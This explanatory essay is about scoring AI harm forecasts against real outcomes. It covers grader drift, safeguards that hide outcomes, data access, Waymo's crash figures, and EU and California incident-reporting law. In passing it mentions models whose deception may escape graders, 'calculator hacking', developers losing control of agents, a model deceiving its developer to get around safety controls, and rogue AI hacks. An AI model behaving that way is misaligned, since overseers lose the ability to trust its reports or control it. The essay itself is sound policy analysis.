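A calibration record pairs each forecast with an outcome. Developers already have years of logs showing how people use AI, but the forecasts are missing. OpenAI's early fears about GPT-2 and GPT-3 included no predicted rates that could be scored. A company could start now by writing down what share of next quarter's conversations it expects to involve coursework.

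Forecasts of harm rarely include a number and a date. The predictions for the laboratory biology trial included both, but they were about the result of an experiment, which is easier to observe than real-world harm.

A car company can easily observe outcomes by counting sales. An AI developer can read its model's replies, but a grader has to recognize the misbehavior in them. If the grader catches 80% of cases with one model and 40% with the next, the measured rate will halve even if both models misbehave equally often. Williams and colleagues warn that this could happen with deception, because graders rely on the model's written reasoning and future models may reason less legibly. Logs record human use more directly, apart from classification errors. Most harm happens after the user leaves the chat, where the developer can't see it.

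### Stable bias and similar systems

There is a good argument that the bias in behavior forecasts should be stable, at least for a while. If the simulated software differs from the real product, that difference will probably cause similar errors each time. But a developer that finds the difference will want to fix it, and once it does, the old correction will no longer apply. Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecasts for the previous release's gap between simulated and real rates would have worsened about as many of them as it improved.

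A developer therefore has to choose between improving its test and keeping it the same long enough to learn its bias. Improving the test is better when the error is as large as the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. If forecasts are consistently off by 20%, it may be better to leave the test alone and correct the result.

Learning the bias could take years. If the errors for one kind of misbehavior vary around their average by a factor of about two, the developer would need about 12 releases to estimate the average bias to within a factor of 1.5, and about 56 to get within a factor of 1.2. OpenAI made the four releases in the study in about eight months, so 12 would take about two years, as long as the company did not change the test in that time.

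Nobody can measure the bias in forecasts of AI use without a set of those forecasts. The known errors in forecasting harm include both overestimates and underestimates. Experts expected too much visible disruption from AI fakes in the 2024 elections, while OpenAI did not make emotional reliance on ChatGPT a priority until after the GPT-4o update. Lowering every forecast of harm would have reduced the first error but made the second worse.

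The last premise, that the next system will resemble the previous one, is reasonable for most upgrades but not for a model that suddenly gains new abilities. Williams and colleagues also list things that can change usage even without a new model, including world news, the time of year and new tools from other companies. A change in privacy rules could alter which conversations researchers may replay.

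Harm can change even when behavior and use do not. Suppose an assistant enters the wrong amount in one of every 10,000 payments it prepares. If its customers' banks start checking these payments before sending them, the same mistakes will do less harm. Harm can also increase when people come to trust an assistant and stop checking its work.

### Forecasts that prevent their own test

A company that forecasts high sales wants the forecast to come true, but a developer that forecasts harm should try to prevent that harm. If the developer succeeds, it can't observe the outcome that would have tested its forecast.

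Suppose that a simulation forecasts 50 dangerous replies per 100,000, so the developer adds a filter. After release, only 5 per 100,000 reach users. The forecast may have been right, with the filter stopping 90% of dangerous replies. Or it may have been ten times too high, with the filter stopping none. The relationship is:

**observed rate = q × (1 − e)**

Here *q* is the rate without the safeguard and *e* is the share of dangerous replies that the safeguard stops. A single observed rate can't determine both.

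The developer can solve this problem for a filter by recording what it blocks. If the filter blocks 45 dangerous replies per 100,000 and 5 get through, *q* is 50 and the forecast was right. This doesn't work if the developer retrains the model or cancels its release, because the version the forecast described never reaches the public. The developer should then mark the original forecast as untested and make a new one for any version it releases. Otherwise critics may count the original forecast as a false alarm, or the developer may claim that it averted a disaster.

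Safeguards can also hide demand. If a company expects teenagers to seek romantic roleplay and bars them from it, the company will not learn how many would have tried, because its records of blocked attempts will not include those who heard about the ban and stayed away.

It may be impossible to build a calibration record for the worst harms. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may not have been useful enough, or nobody may have tried. A company could find out which by turning the safeguards off for a random group of users, but that would be indefensible. A small randomized comparison would be acceptable for a mild fault such as flattery.

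### Who holds the outcomes

OpenAI writes its forecasts, designs the graders, keeps the conversations and decides what to publish. Sheahan and Carroll, who work there, point out that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the companies that built them. Sales forecasts have long had a similar problem, since the firms that sold the forecasts also did most of the checking. But shops and market research firms keep their own sales figures, so outsiders can sometimes check a forecast without the company's help.

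Privacy is a good reason to withhold people's conversations, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold a count. A developer benefits commercially from low reported misbehavior rates and can influence them through many defensible choices, such as which categories to track or how strict to make the grader. It may also fear lawsuits. California's complaint against OpenAI uses the company's own count of times it lost control of its agents, and another company's lawyers might conclude that keeping such a count is riskier than not keeping one.

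The published results may still be right despite this conflict of interest. Williams and colleagues reported an unfavorable result, that their method failed to beat a naive baseline. The greater danger is probably that companies will publish such studies only when the results are good.

An outside auditor could check the results without removing any conversations from the company's computers. The auditor would choose a random sample, run the agreed grader on those computers, and publish only the totals. It would also need to read some of the replies to make sure the grader worked.

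Public conversations offer a weaker check. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models in each of 18 categories of misbehavior, once by their rates on the public WildChat conversations and once by their rates in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean they always matched. That makes the public data useful for comparing models but not for estimating precise rates. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public datasets like WildChat against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public ones.

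### How to build the record

A useful record starts with a forecast that the developer writes down and dates before release. The forecast should name the exact version of the model, the product, the safeguards and the period it covers, and give the expected rate with a range. If a developer publishes 40 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 36 of the observed rates should fall inside them. If only 20 do, the developer is overconfident, even if its typical error is small.

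The developer then has to finalize its grading instructions before it sees the outcomes, as Williams and colleagues did. After release, they look for important kinds of misbehavior missing from their list, check whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and measure how close each forecast was.

Publishing every result matters because selection can make a worthless method look good. If a developer predicts the direction of 20 changes by tossing a coin, it will get about 10 right. Publishing only those 10 would give it a perfect record. Each entry should also include the naive baseline, the last observed rate, so that readers can tell whether the test improved on it.

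Developers now publish some of what a calibration record needs. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these documents describe how a company plans to manage risks, so they can't be scored like forecasts. Ziosi and colleagues say adoption of documents such as system cards is uneven. Anthropic publishes detailed figures on how people use Claude, which could be used to score forecasts if it published those too.

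OpenAI's system cards come closest to a calibration record. The table compares their forecasts of harassment per 100,000 replies with the actual rates that Williams and colleagues measured.

| Model | Forecast in system card | Previous model's real rate | Real rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 63.4 | Not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.6 | Not published | Not published |

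Only the first row is complete. If the card and the study used the same grading, using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been more accurate than the forecast. One comparison is not enough to judge the method, but OpenAI has already collected much of what it would need to complete the other rows.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide an example of a good record of outcomes. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

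Unlike most lists of AI incidents, the figure includes a denominator, the number of miles, and a comparison with what human drivers would have done. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 180. Chance would typically move a count of that size by only about 13, so it could not explain the difference.

The choice of comparison could affect the result more than chance. People don't report every minor crash, while a driverless car records nearly everything, and crash rates differ between city streets and country roads. Waymo adjusted for these differences itself, so an independent analysis would be valuable. Still, outsiders can check some of this record, because a crash on a public street often results in a police report, an insurance claim or an injured person who can complain.

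The 82% figure also applies only to injury crashes. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. By the 3/*n* formula, even 270 million miles without a death would only bring the upper limit on the death rate down to about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

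Waymo said these failures caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The 82% figure could still be correct, because a low average rate of harm is compatible with dangerous behavior in an unusual situation, especially if few of the miles came from that situation. A company therefore needs to record behavior as well as harm, with separate figures for freeways, construction zones and city streets.

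The record also goes out of date as the cars change. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Any fix that changes how the cars drive makes the earlier miles a little less informative about the current system.

Waymo's figures are outcomes, and they would test its pre-release methods only if it had also published the crash rate those methods predicted. A chatbot developer would have more trouble measuring outcomes. It could count them per conversation instead of per mile, but it rarely learns what happened after a conversation, and it is often unclear what the person would have done without the chatbot. AI systems in hospitals and clinics are better candidates for a calibration record because staff already record visits and outcomes. The trial in Nairobi also had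 a comparison group of clinicians without the tool.

### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for systems it classifies as high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

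High-risk systems include some that companies use in hiring or education, and some that are part of products such as medical devices. Their developers must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the deadlines. A developer normally has 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

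The duty to report formally began on August 2, 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out how developers must test them. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before those dates. Most systems already on sale by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

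The Digital Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Each company can therefore monitor what matters for its product, but results will be harder to compare.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a report that includes the results of their safety assessments before releasing a new leading model, according to the National Law Review. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but they have only 24 hours when an incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

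The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A California Assembly committee analysis says the bill defined catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

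The attack on Hugging Face tested this definition within seven months, and the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

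### Matching incident reports to tests

California will have both test results and incident reports to compare, since developers publish test results before release and report incidents afterward. But state officials will be the only outsiders who see most of the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary. If a summary lists three losses of control, a researcher won't be able to tell which models were involved or how those models had scored.

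Officials could match the reports themselves, but they would have little information to use. Goodwin's list of what a report includes begins with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. None of these shows how often people used the model or what its developer had forecast. Because the reporting threshold is high, there may also be few reports or none in most years, and a year without reports is only weak evidence of safety.

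European authorities may eventually be in a better position, because they will be able to compare an incident with the technical documentation required for high-risk systems. Monitoring after sale could also supply the missing denominator, the amount of use. But without a required template, companies may count use in different ways, and the postponed rules will not apply to the first of these systems until December 2027.

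SB 53 is partly meant to produce such evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks before lawmakers decide on further rules, and says California needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The reports would be much more useful for judging tests if they also included the exact version of the model, how much it was used in the period before the incident, and whatever the developer had predicted about that kind of failure. The state could delay publishing these details if they would reveal a security flaw. It would also need to collect reports of less serious failures, because forecasters can learn more from many small errors than from one catastrophe.
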